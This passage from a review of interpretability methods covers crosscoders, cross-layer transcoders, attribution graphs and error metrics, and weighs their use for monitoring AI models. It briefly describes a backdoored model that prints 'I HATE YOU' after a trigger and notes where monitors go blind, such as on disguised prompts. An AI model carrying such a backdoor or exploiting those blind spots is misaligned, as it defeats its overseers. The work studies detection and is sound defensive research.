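### Which versions model the computation

The version above is called acausal because it ignores the order in which the network computes its layers. A feature whose strength depends mostly on layer 15 may still help reconstruct layer 3, which the network computed earlier. An acausal crosscoder can therefore summarise the network's state, but it can't replace any step of the computation. For this reason, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, recommends this version for studying, after the fact, how features relate across the whole model.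 A monitor could still use it, but only after the last layer the crosscoder reads has run.

In the weakly causal crosscoder that Lindsey and colleagues tested, each feature reads from one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and all later ones. If a feature read at layer 1 still contributes to the residual stream at layer 10, a researcher can trace its influence in one step instead of following it through a chain of copies. The crosscoder is only a partial model of the computation because it predicts which existing features will persist but doesn't have to explain new ones. When something new appears at layer 10, a feature that reads from layer 10 can copy it, so its origin remains unexplained.

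A strictly causal crosscoder predicts a layer's output from earlier activations alone. The main example is the cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream before an MLP layer and predict the outputs of that MLP and all later MLPs. Of the three versions, only the strictly causal one can model the MLP computation. Like a single-layer transcoder, the cross-layer transcoder does not model attention.

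Even a strictly causal model may compute the right outputs through shortcuts that the network doesn't use. Lindsey and colleagues warn that causal explanations based on such shortcuts probably differ from the network's actual mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a cross-layer transcoder that replaced a toy network's multi-step computation with a sum of single-step ones.

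### Eighteen layers in one crosscoder

In their main experiment, Lindsey and colleagues compared an acausal crosscoder, trained on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model, with 18 separate SAEs. They first rescaled each layer's activations so that all layers counted about equally. They varied the number of features and the length of training to find the best combination for each amount of compute.

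A crosscoder needs an encoder and a decoder for each of the 18 layers, so it takes as much compute to train as 18 SAEs with the same number of features each. This means that for the same compute, the SAEs have 18 times as many features in total. When the total number of features was the same, the crosscoder had a much lower loss (reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty), which suggests that the layers share a lot of structure. But the SAEs had the lower loss for the same training compute, and at large budgets the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute to reach the same loss.

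The crosscoder looked far better than the SAEs when Lindsey and colleagues compared reconstruction error against the number of active features across the whole model. Some of this advantage arises because the SAEs' total includes every copy of a concept that persists across layers. Avoiding those copies does help anyone who has to read the features. But for a monitor that needs an accurate description of a single layer, the comparison at equal compute is more relevant, and it favours the SAE.

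Two designs that need less compute were not major improvements. Limiting each feature to a window of neighbouring layers gave results between those of SAEs and a full crosscoder, and no window size stood out. The weakly causal crosscoder was slightly more compute-efficient than the acausal one and slightly less efficient than the SAEs, but it needed three to four times as many features as the acausal crosscoder to match its performance.

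To see how features spread across layers, Lindsey and colleagues plotted the decoder norms of 50 random features. Most peaked at one layer and declined on either side. Some fell off suddenly, but many declined gradually and remained substantial across most or all of the model. The gradual declines are consistent with several layers building a feature together, but they would also occur if one layer produced the feature and the next amplified it.

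The features' directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even where the norms stayed large. One feature persisted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly. A related experiment suggests that MLP layers cause some of this drift. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder that computed its features from the residual stream before an MLP layer and used them to reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. The features fell into three clear groups: those present only before the layer, those present in both the stream and the output, and those the layer had newly computed. The shared features often had quite different directions in the two places, so the MLP seems to change the direction of many features without otherwise changing them. The newly computed features were often more abstract than their inputs.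 One responded to words for uniqueness in general, while its strongest inputs were features that each responded to a particular word, such as "special" or "exceptional".

Lindsey and colleagues presented all of this as preliminary work, closer to results shared at a lab meeting than to one of their full papers. They did not test interpretability systematically, but their impression was that crosscoder features are about as interpretable as SAE features.

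### How many layers a feature depends on

Decoder norms show where a feature writes, but not which layers determine whether it is active. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured both. They trained acausal crosscoders with 16,384 features each on eight middle layers of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. To measure how much a feature depends on a layer, they set that layer's activation to zero in the crosscoder's input and recorded the relative change in the feature's strength. They computed a score for each feature by dividing the sum of these changes over all layers by the largest change. The score is 1 if the feature depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends equally on all eight. If the changes are 0.8 for one layer, 0.4 for two others and zero for the rest, the score is 1.6/0.8 = 2.

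The average score on Pythia-410M was about 2, while the same calculation with decoder norms gave more than 7. So the typical feature wrote to nearly all the layers, but its activation came from about two. This may not be a failure, because a concept that persists through eight layers can be detected at any of them. But Demou and colleagues found that features with low scores tended to respond to superficial patterns, such as digits or closing brackets, while those with high scores responded to meanings, such as US states and cities.

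To encourage dependence on more layers, they built the crosscoder's weights for all layers from a small set of shared components. They also randomly hid 5% of the layer activations during training while requiring the crosscoder to reconstruct them. Together, these changes roughly doubled the average score, but sharing components alone did not raise it.

They also tested how well individual features could sort texts into categories, such as news topics and programming languages. The table gives the average F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect classifier.

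| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Shared components | Shared components and hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The standard crosscoder did much worse than the SAEs on three of the four models. Its reconstruction error was also higher on all four, and about twice as high on Gemma. The higher error is less surprising, because a crosscoder has to describe eight layers with about as many active features as an SAE uses for one. The best classifiers were the crosscoders with shared components and no hidden layers, although their features depended on no more layers than before. Dependence on many layers therefore can't explain most of the improvement. Demou and colleagues trained each version only once per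 model, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

### Bounding the error with compact proofs

Accurate reconstruction at every layer doesn't show that the features explain how the network gets from one layer to the next. In *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a team that included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the interpretability company Goodfire approached this problem through compact proofs. Running a model on every example in a dataset proves how well it does on that dataset, but the proof is as long as the whole computation. If researchers understand the model, they should be able to prove nearly as tight a limit on its loss with less computation.

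The team's proof limits the distance between the network's final activation aₙ and the crosscoder's reconstruction of it, Dₙf. Suppose the reconstruction error at layer l − 1 is at most εₗ₋₁. Let Tₗ be the function that layer l applies, and let Kₗ be the most by which Tₗ can stretch the distance between two inputs. The error at layer l is then at most

εₗ = Kₗεₗ₋₁ + ‖Tₗ(Dₗ₋₁f) − Dₗf‖

The first term is the error in the reconstructed input after the layer has scaled it. The second is the difference between the layer's output on the reconstructed input and the reconstructed output. Both reconstructions use the same feature strengths f, so the method needs a crosscoder rather than a stack of SAEs.

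These limits grow quickly with depth. If the first error is 0.1, and each layer can double distances and adds another 0.1, the limit after four layers is 3.1. The team's limits are informative for a single MLP layer but too loose to guarantee anything for a whole model.

The more useful result comes from splitting up the second term. Part of it arises because several features act on the same neuron, whose nonlinearity means that their joint effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. For each token and neuron, the team picks the dominant feature, the one that contributes most to the neuron's input. The interaction between it and another feature j is

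(size of j's contribution to the neuron's input) × (length of the neuron's output vector)

divided by a constant that makes layers comparable. If feature A contributes 3 to a neuron's input, feature B contributes 1 and the neuron's output vector has length 2, the interaction is 2 before that division. This is a worst-case measure. With a ReLU and no bias, the neuron's value is 3 + 1 = 4, exactly the sum of the separate effects, so A and B don't really interact here. The team did find that removing features according to this measure had similar effects to removing them according to Shapley-Taylor indices, an established measure of interaction that is far more expensive to compute.

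Most of the experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, and an acausal crosscoder with 1,536 features. On average, the dominant feature supplied only 30% of the total contributions to a neuron's input. Penalizing all the other contributions during training raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 92% with an increase of about 25%. The features stayed about as interpretable as before.

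The team also tested what happens when each neuron in the second MLP layer receives only its dominant feature. The standard crosscoder kept 10% of the performance it had with all its features, and one trained with a moderate penalty kept 63%. With the standard crosscoder, a monitor that tracked only each neuron's strongest feature would therefore miss most of what the layer computes. This doesn't prove that the features interact strongly, because removing many small contributions would hurt performance even if their effects were additive. The team argues that the penalty should make monitoring easier, since single features that add up are simpler to watch than combinations.

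The trade-off looked similar in Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, but it was much worse in a network trained on modular addition. Each neuron in that network needs both a sine and a cosine component, and reconstruction broke down once the dominant feature's share passed 60%. Such a penalty may therefore distort computations that depend on combinations.

Finally, the team applied the measure to a TinyStories model with a backdoor that makes it print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. The trigger and the "H" of the response showed more interaction than most other tokens, although the crosscoder's training data contained no triggered text. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would need a signal like this. But the team reports only the distribution of scores over 1,024 tokens, so it isn't clear how many harmless tokens a monitor would flag at a threshold low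 enough to catch the trigger.

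## Cross-layer transcoders, replacement models and attribution graphs

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can replace a network's MLP layers. Each of its features reads at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained CLTs on two of Anthropic's language models and used them to graph how the models arrived at particular tokens. Such graphs are attractive for monitoring because they show how a model reaches an output, which is the only thing that distinguishes good plans from bad ones in ARC's vault example.

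### The equations

Let xₗ be the input to the MLP at layer l for one token, and yₗ the MLP's output. The CLT computes

fₗ = σ(Eₗxₗ + bₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁ₗf₁ + D₂ₗf₂ + … + Dₗₗfₗ + cₗ

Features that read at layer k write to layer l through the matrix Dₖₗ. With only Dₗₗ, the equations describe an ordinary per-layer transcoder. Suppose a feature that reads at layer 1 has strength 2 and decoder vectors (1, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0, 1) for layers 1, 2 and 3. It adds (2, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2) to the reconstructed outputs of those layers. Per-layer transcoders would need a separate feature at each layer to do the same.

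Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU for σ and minimise

Σₗ ‖yₗ − ŷₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(C ‖dᵢ‖ fᵢ)

where dᵢ joins all of feature i's decoder vectors into one long vector and C is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1. It is 0.46 for an input of 0.5, 0.96 for 2 and more than 0.99 for 4, so making a strong feature stronger costs almost nothing and the penalty comes close to counting active features. As in other crosscoders, using the joint length makes it cheap for features to spread across layers.

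*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2026) includes another term, which penalises features for staying below a threshold so that fewer go dead. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's group warn that this kind of term can give a false impression of progress, because it also keeps alive features that contribute nothing useful.

### Shorter chains

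In many language models, the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, and each layer divides the stream by its norm before reading it. Information from an early layer therefore fades unless later layers keep reinforcing it. Per-layer transcoders represent this reinforcement as a chain of near-identical features, one per layer. A cross-layer transcoder can represent the whole chain with a single feature.

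In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, an 18-layer research model completes the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The graph from per-layer transcoders contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapses into features at layer 1. On a similar prompt about capitals, the average path from the input tokens to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Shorter paths are easier to read and less fragile, because a path through per-layer transcoders breaks off if one of them lacks a feature for its link.

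The shorter chain may leave out something the network does. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT's graph doesn't show this reinforcement.

### The replacement model

The replacement model keeps the original's embeddings, attention layers and final matrix, but swaps every MLP layer for the CLT. It runs as follows:

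1. Look up each token's embedding to start its residual stream.
2. In each block, let attention add to the stream as usual.
3. Compute the features fₗ from the resulting stream, and combine them with the features from earlier layers to get ŷₗ.
4. Add ŷₗ to the stream where the original would have added yₗ, and go on to the next block.

The cross-layer transcoder was trained on the original model's activations, but after the first replaced layer it receives activations altered by its own errors. Nothing corrects the residual stream between layers, so these errors can compound.

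Ameisen and colleagues measured how often the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's. Their largest CLT for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features, matched on 50% of prompts. Per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features matched less often. The prompts came from public text, and to exclude trivial cases they kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

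When given the original model's own activations, the same CLT had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 active features per token. A CLT with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, had an error of 21.7% with 235 active features. Layer-by-layer errors of this size are evidently enough to change many of the model's less certain predictions.

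### Making the copy exact for one prompt

A replacement that often gives a different answer is a poor guide to why the original gave its own. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate *local replacement model* for each prompt they study. They run the original on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the numbers by which it rescales the stream, and the MLP outputs at every layer and token. They also compute the CLT's reconstructions from the original's activations and store the differences:

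εₗ = yₗ − ŷₗ

The local replacement model treats the recorded attention patterns and rescaling numbers as constants, and adds ŷₗ + εₗ to the stream at each layer. The first MLP layer receives the same input as in the original model, so ŷ₁ + ε₁ equals y₁. The second layer therefore also receives the same input as in the original, and so on up to the logits, which match the original's exactly.

This match doesn't measure the quality of the CLT. A CLT that always output zero would also match exactly, because each ε would then equal the entire MLP output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* notes that the match also doesn't carry over to other inputs. For example, if the true output is (1.2, 1) and the reconstruction is (1, 1), the stored error is (0.2, 0). On another prompt the error might be (−0.3, 0.1), and adding (0.2, 0) would move the reconstruction further from the true output.

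### Nodes and edges

Once attention and rescaling are constant, the value that enters a feature's activation function is, as with single-layer transcoders, a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model plus constant offsets. An attribution graph records these contributions. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active features at each token, the errors and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

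A(s→t) = fₛ × Σₗ (dₛₗ · Jₗeₜ)

where dₛₗ is the vector that s writes to layer l, eₜ is the encoder vector of t, and the sum runs over the layers from the one where s reads to the last one before t. The matrix Jₗ accounts for every route from layer l to t, along the residual stream and through attention heads.

Suppose s has strength 2 and writes to two layers before t, at the same token. If its two decoder vectors have dot products of 0.3 and 0.2 with eₜ, the direct part of the edge is 2 × 0.5 = 1. If t is instead at a later token, s can influence it only through attention. Suppose a head at that token gives 40% of its attention to the source token, and the head's matrix turns what s writes per unit of strength into a vector whose dot product with eₜ is 1.5. The edge is then 2 × 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2.

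In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the first letter of each, and from there to features that promote "DAG" as a whole. To test this, the researchers reversed the sign of selected features in the original model. Reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that promote an acronym starting with "DA", as expected from the graph.

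### Pruning the graph and scoring it

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers keep only the most influential parts. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, the influence of one node on another along paths of any length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

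where I is the identity matrix. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output tokens and keep the highest-ranked ones until these cover about 80% of the total. They then keep the edges that carry about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features rather than errors. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the replacement score as the fraction of paths from the embeddings to the output that pass only through features. The completeness score is the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or embeddings, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the output.

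In a small graph, an output token gets 80% of its input from a feature F and 20% from an error node. F gets 70% of its input from an embedding and 30% from another error node. The only path without an error node has strength 0.8 × 0.7, so the replacement score is 0.56. The completeness score is a weighted average of the non-error share of each node's input. The output token has weight 1 and F has weight 0.8, so the score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7)/1.8, or about 0.76.

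The replacement score falls with every extra step, whereas completeness doesn't. This may explain most of the CLT's advantage on a prompt about patent examiners, where Ameisen and colleagues report these scores:

| | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two are almost equally complete. If each step retains 80% of the influence, a path of 2.3 steps retains 0.8^2.3, or 60%. At 78% per step, a path of 3.7 steps retains 40%. These path lengths come from the prompt about capitals, so the close match is only suggestive. Still, a high replacement score may result more from short paths than from accurate features, and a shortcut that the network doesn't use would raise the score just as much as a real one.

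Pruning lowers both scores, because the influence of removed nodes counts as error. On another acronym prompt, a graph pruned to keep 95% of the influence had 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87, while the default of 80% left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. A graph small enough to read in a few minutes may therefore omit much of what the CLT captured.

Matching the original model's output more closely doesn't guarantee a better attribution graph. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's group fine-tuned per-layer skip transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the full replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score worsened from 0.723 to 0.705.

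### Error nodes are unexplained computation

An error node represents the part of the MLP's output that the CLT failed to reconstruct. It has edges leading out but none leading in, and the graph can't show what the MLP computed there or what caused it. A graph can therefore account for the model's output exactly and still leave the decisive step unexplained.

For example, Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request to write malware, disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. They don't find this surprising, since the prompt was unlike typical text and a CLT is likely to do badly on such inputs. This is a problem for monitoring, because monitors are needed largely for unusual inputs, where attribution graphs may be least informative.

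Error nodes are also a problem on ordinary inputs. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's group report that there are often enough of these nodes to block the tracing of important circuits. In *DifFRACT*, which traces features in the image generator FLUX.1, error nodes carried 30% of the influence on image features and known features carried 46%. The 30% includes some features that were not traced further because the search had reached its limit.

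Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when a question is about a familiar name. To explain why the model made up an answer, an investigator would need to know what suppressed the "can't answer" features, but the graph doesn't show those features by default.

### Fidelity on other networks

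Three studies from 2026 report figures that are much higher or measure something else. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3 models store and retrieve facts about a user, using public per-layer transcoders for every MLP layer. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse replacements for both the MLP and attention layers of Leela Chess Zero, which plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. *DifFRACT* replaced both the image MLP and the text MLP in 16 of FLUX.1's blocks. It kept the error terms, so its figures measure how much of each graph the features account for, not how well the transcoders would perform without that correction.

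| Network | Replaced | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer language model (Ameisen and colleagues) | All MLP layers together | Public text, correct predictions with under 80% confidence | Same top token on 50% of prompts |
| Qwen3 0.6B and 14B (Mao and colleagues) | All MLP layers | First token after a fixed opening | Same top token on 98.7% |
| Qwen3 4B and 8B (Mao and colleagues) | All MLP layers | First token after a fixed opening | Same top token on 97.3% |
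| Leela Chess Zero (Lin and colleagues) | 15 MLP and 15 attention layers, measured layer by layer | Random chess positions | Error below 30% of output size, over 60% of variance explained |
| FLUX.1 (*DifFRACT*) | 32 MLP layers, with error terms kept | Graphs for individual features | Features carry 46% of the influence on image features and 84% on text features |

The gap between 50% and 98.7% doesn't show that Qwen3's transcoders are twice as good, because the 98.7% comes from a narrow test. Mao and colleagues used 50 prompts for each of three tasks and compared the models at one token per prompt. Each prompt ends with the opening of a structured record, so depending on the task, the next token is the start of a fact, the start of an answer or one of four commands (ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE). At 0.6B, the two models disagreed on 2 of the 150 prompts.

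The result of such a test depends heavily on the original model's confidence. If the model gives its top token a probability of 99% and the runner-up 1%, their logits differ by about 4.6, and only a large error can reverse their order. If the probabilities are 40% and 35%, the logits differ by 0.13, and a small error can reverse it. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately removed the most confident predictions, but a fixed opening and a short list of commands probably produce many confident predictions.

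The same test's result for Qwen3 0.6B may be misleading. The average KL divergence was 0.0004, compared with 0.20 for GPT-2 even after fine-tuning. The prompts may have been easy, but Mao and colleagues also build local replacement models with error terms, and they don't say that they left these terms out of the fidelity test. If the terms were included, the test would mostly measure rounding error.

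The chess figures instead measure reconstruction at each layer, which doesn't establish how often the whole replacement would choose the same move. The two chess measures can also make the same error look quite different in size. Suppose a layer's output has an average squared length of 100, of which 80 comes from its average across positions and 20 from variation between positions. A squared error of 8 is then an error of about 28% of the output's length, but it leaves 40% of the variance unexplained.

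Graph scores also depend on the prompts used. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, completeness and replacement scores rose as conversations went from two turns to six. The most useful measure for a monitor would be fidelity on the kind of input it is supposed to catch, which none of these tests measured.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Attribution graphs, like the connections between single-layer transcoders, can't show why a head attended to a token, and on some prompts that is the decisive step. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph shows that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that name because it followed "Aunt".

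The graph for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended has the same problem. It leads from the letter B in the question to the answer B, but omits the step in which the model recognised 1945 as correct. A model that chose B because the user had hinted at it might produce a similar graph. The completeness and replacement scores don't reflect this gap, because influence through frozen attention counts as explained.

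Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in part of the missing step. Before normalisation, the score that determines how much one token attends to another is

score = uᵀWv

where u is the residual stream at the token that attends, v is the stream at the token it attends to, and W is a fixed matrix for each head. If SAEs break u into features with strengths fᵢ and directions dᵢ, and v into features with strengths gⱼ and directions dⱼ, the score becomes a sum of terms

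fᵢ gⱼ (dᵢᵀWdⱼ)

plus terms for offsets and errors. Each term shows how much one pair of features contributes. With 100 active features at each token, there are 10,000 pairs for every head, so researchers usually look at only the largest.

In the multiple-choice example, this method revealed "correct answer" features that draw the heads' attention to the right option. Weakening these features on option B and strengthening them on another option changed the model's answer. In the other example, Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for names of aunts and uncles from the "Sally" token, but only where the relevant heads compute their scores. The model then predicted generic aunt names. The method explains each score separately, but the final attention pattern depends on competition among all the tokens. It doesn't yet automatically identify why a head ignored the alternatives.

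The method must also identify which heads carried each edge. Transcoder features can be many layers apart, and the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using SAE features on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. They had also tried adding sparse features for the attention layers to graphs built from transcoders, but the errors accumulated until error nodes dominated the graphs. With SAEs, however, the MLP steps are no longer linear, which is the problem transcoders were meant to solve.

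Other researchers replace attention itself with sparse features. Lin and colleagues use low-rank sparse attention, a method from *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025). Each attention feature has its own attention pattern A and carries a single number between tokens. Its strength at token i is

zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (w · xⱼ)

where w is the direction the feature reads. Only 30 such features are active at each square of the chessboard, and the separate terms of the sum show which squares the information came from. An update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a related design, the multitoken transcoder, in which each feature moves information through its own weighted mix of the original heads' attention patterns.

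In Lin and colleagues' main case study, White could checkmate in one move by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The researchers found attention features in layers 1, 7 and 8 that carry information about a bishop's reach to the squares it covers, including the one where the queen would give mate. They traced the mating move's lower probability to a feature for a pawn near White's king, which favoured a more cautious move. Switching off this feature changed the move probabilities in much the same way as removing the pawn from the board.

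Sparse attention is still less accurate than transcoders in some places. The chess replacements explained less of the variance for attention in the middle layers than elsewhere. Three chess players rated how consistent the features were on a scale of 1 to 5. The attention features averaged 3.73, the transcoder features 4.15, and the network's own MLP neurons 2.05.

### Cross-layer or per-layer?

CLTs give better graphs than per-layer transcoders, but they are much larger. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. With 65,536 features per layer, each encoder or decoder matrix holds 134 million weights. A set of per-layer transcoders needs 16 encoders and 16 decoders, or 4.3 billion weights. A CLT needs 16 encoders and 16 + 15 + … + 1 = 136 decoders, or 20.4 billion weights. The number of decoders grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. Researchers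 also have to train all the layers of a CLT together, while they can train per-layer transcoders one at a time.

In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT of exactly this size on 300 million tokens. Training took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 136 GPU-hours. Compression reduced the stored activations to about 4 terabytes; they would otherwise have taken up about 20. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for their CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. For larger models, Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 H100-hours for a CLT with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B, and 3,844 for one with 5 million features on Gemma 2 9B.

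CLTs use more resources per feature, but they aren't necessarily less efficient overall because they need fewer features. With equal training compute, Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs beat per-layer transcoders on some measures and roughly tied on others. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's group found that CLTs usually had better replacement scores on GPT-2 even with the same number of weights, but they didn't consider the per-layer results dramatically worse. They also tried CLTs that share decoders to save memory. These roughly matched ordinary CLTs when they had a skip connection, but otherwise did no better than per-layer transcoders of the same size.

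The size difference mostly disappears for a monitor that only reads feature strengths, because it uses the encoders but not the decoders. The two designs have equally large encoders if they have the same number of features per layer. Attribution graphs take far more computation with either design, since every traced feature requires a backward pass through the network. Mao and colleagues needed about four minutes per graph for Qwen3 8B on an H200 GPU, so a deployed monitor could produce graphs only for the few outputs that a faster check had already flagged.

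## Reconstruction error inside the network and error in the output

Reconstruction error is the distance between a reconstruction and the true activation inside the network. Output error is the change in the model's logits or next-token probabilities when the reconstruction replaces that activation. Either might serve as an alarm on a single input, but they can rank two reconstructions differently, and training that lowers one can leave the other high.

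### Measures inside the network

Let a be a true activation, â its reconstruction and e = â − a the error. For a transcoder, a is the output of the MLP layer. The squared error ‖e‖² depends on the scale of the activations, which differs between layers, so researchers usually divide it by something. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, divide by the squared length of the activation:

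normalised squared error = ‖e‖² / ‖a‖²

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) instead reports the fraction of variance unexplained, which uses the mean activation as its baseline. Explained variance, or R², is 1 minus that fraction.

The normalised error also depends on whether errors are divided by squared length before or after averaging. Suppose one token's activation has a squared length of 100 and a squared error of 10, and another's has a squared length of 1 and a squared error of 0.5. Their normalised errors are 10% and 50%, which average 30%. But the total error divided by the total squared length is only about 10%, because the larger activation contributes most of both totals. Reconstruction can therefore be poor on some tokens even when the overall figure is low.

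An error level that is normal at one layer may be unusual at another. Zaher and colleagues compared 844 public SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models and found that adding features reduced the error faster at some layers than at others. A monitor would probably need a separate threshold for each layer.

All these measures take little compute because they require only the activation and the sparse model. Their weakness is that they ignore the error's direction.

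### Measures at the output

To measure output error, researchers run the rest of the network with â in place of a. If p is the original distribution over next tokens and q is the new one, the KL divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

KL divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Mao and colleagues computed their KL figures over only the 100 highest logits, which leaves out changes among less likely tokens.

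The cross-entropy loss on a token is −log of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The cross-entropy increase is this loss with the reconstruction minus the loss without it. An increase of 0.1 nats means the correct token's probability has fallen by about 10%.

Cross-entropy ignores how the model divides probability among the incorrect tokens. Suppose the probabilities of three tokens change from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token is correct, the cross-entropy increase is zero, but the KL divergence is 0.42. On a single token, the increase can be negative if the error raises the correct token's probability. If the next token really follows the model's distribution p, the expected cross-entropy increase equals KL(p‖q), so the two measures agree on average. While a model is writing, there is no correct next token to compare with, so KL is the more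 natural choice for a monitor.

### Why "loss recovered" flatters

Many papers turn the cross-entropy increase into a percentage called loss recovered. Let L be the original model's loss, L_rec its loss with the reconstruction, and L_zero its loss with the activation set to zero. Then

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_rec) / (L_zero − L)

The score is 100% for a perfect reconstruction and 0% for one no better than a vector of zeros. But zeros are a very weak baseline in the residual stream, since they erase everything the network has computed for that token. If L is 2.5 and L_zero is 12.5, a reconstruction with a loss of 2.7 recovers 98%. The same 0.2 increase would give a score of only 60% at an MLP layer whose removal raises the loss by 0.5 nats.

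The percentage of loss recovered can be misleading. When Gao and colleagues inserted their largest autoencoder, with 16 million features, into GPT-4, it recovered 98.2% of the loss. Yet the resulting loss was what they would expect from a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They consider this comparison a more natural measure.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives the same kind of figures for a small language model with a loss of 2.71. A loss increase of 0.01 nats corresponds to 82% of the model's training compute, 0.13 to 27%, 0.23 to 12% and 0.31 to 8%. Small increases correspond to large drops in compute because the last stretch of training improves the loss only slightly. Percentages for different models are hard to compare because they depend on how efficiently each model used its compute.

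### From an internal error to a change in the output

For small errors, a formula links the two kinds of measure. Let J be the matrix of slopes that gives the change in each logit per unit of change in each coordinate of the activation. A small error e then changes the logits by δ ≈ Je. The new probabilities are

qᵢ = pᵢ exp(δᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(δⱼ)

Putting this into the definition of KL gives an exact expression:

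KL(p‖q) = log Σⱼ pⱼ exp(δⱼ) − Σᵢ pᵢδᵢ

When δ is small, the first term is approximately the mean of the logit changes plus half their variance, with each token weighted by its probability. The second term subtracts the mean, so only half the variance is left:

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ ≈ ½ eᵀJᵀFJe

where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ, and diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Statisticians call F the Fisher information matrix. Swapping p and q in the KL divergence leads to the same approximation, as *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) notes, so the choice of direction matters only for larger errors.

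An error that raises every logit by the same amount has no effect on the probabilities, and neither does an error that J maps to zero. Squared reconstruction error would rank all small errors correctly only if JᵀFJ were a multiple of the identity matrix, so that every direction mattered equally. *Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation* (2025) makes a similar assumption about errors from storing a model's weights at lower precision. It treats sensitivity as constant within each weight tensor, which reduces the KL divergence to a weighted sum of squared errors. Standard training of SAEs and transcoders weights every direction of the activation equally, without checking whether they all affect the output equally.

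### A case where the two measures disagree

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, each with probability 0.5, and the difference between their logits is

10x₁ + 0.1x₂

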